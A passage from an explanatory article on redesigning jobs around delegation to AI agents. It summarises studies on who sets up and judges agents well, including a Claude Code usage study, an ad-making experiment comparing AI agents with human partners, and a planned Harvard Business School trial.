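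Employers could also redesign jobs around delegation. Microsoft expects people to spend less time producing work and more time setting standards and deciding what to hand over. If they stop producing work altogether, they may lose the skills they need to judge agents' results, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do.

Managing people may be good preparation for such a role. In the Claude Code study, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for, which the study counts as evidence of success.

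*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing a changed role, with a randomised experiment in which people made advertisements with either an AI agent or a human partner. Those working with an agent delegated 17% more work and produced 50% more ads per worker. Their ads had better text but worse images. The experiment varied the partner rather than the amount of delegation, so it can't show how much of the change in output or quality came from delegating more. Still, a team that only counted ads would have missed that it should have kept more control of the images.

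The best person to set up an agent may be someone who already does the work. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial that Harvard Business School researchers registered for February 2026, compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and standard Copilot at one large company. It measures both quality and productivity, so it could show whether local knowledge produces agents that people can trust with more work.
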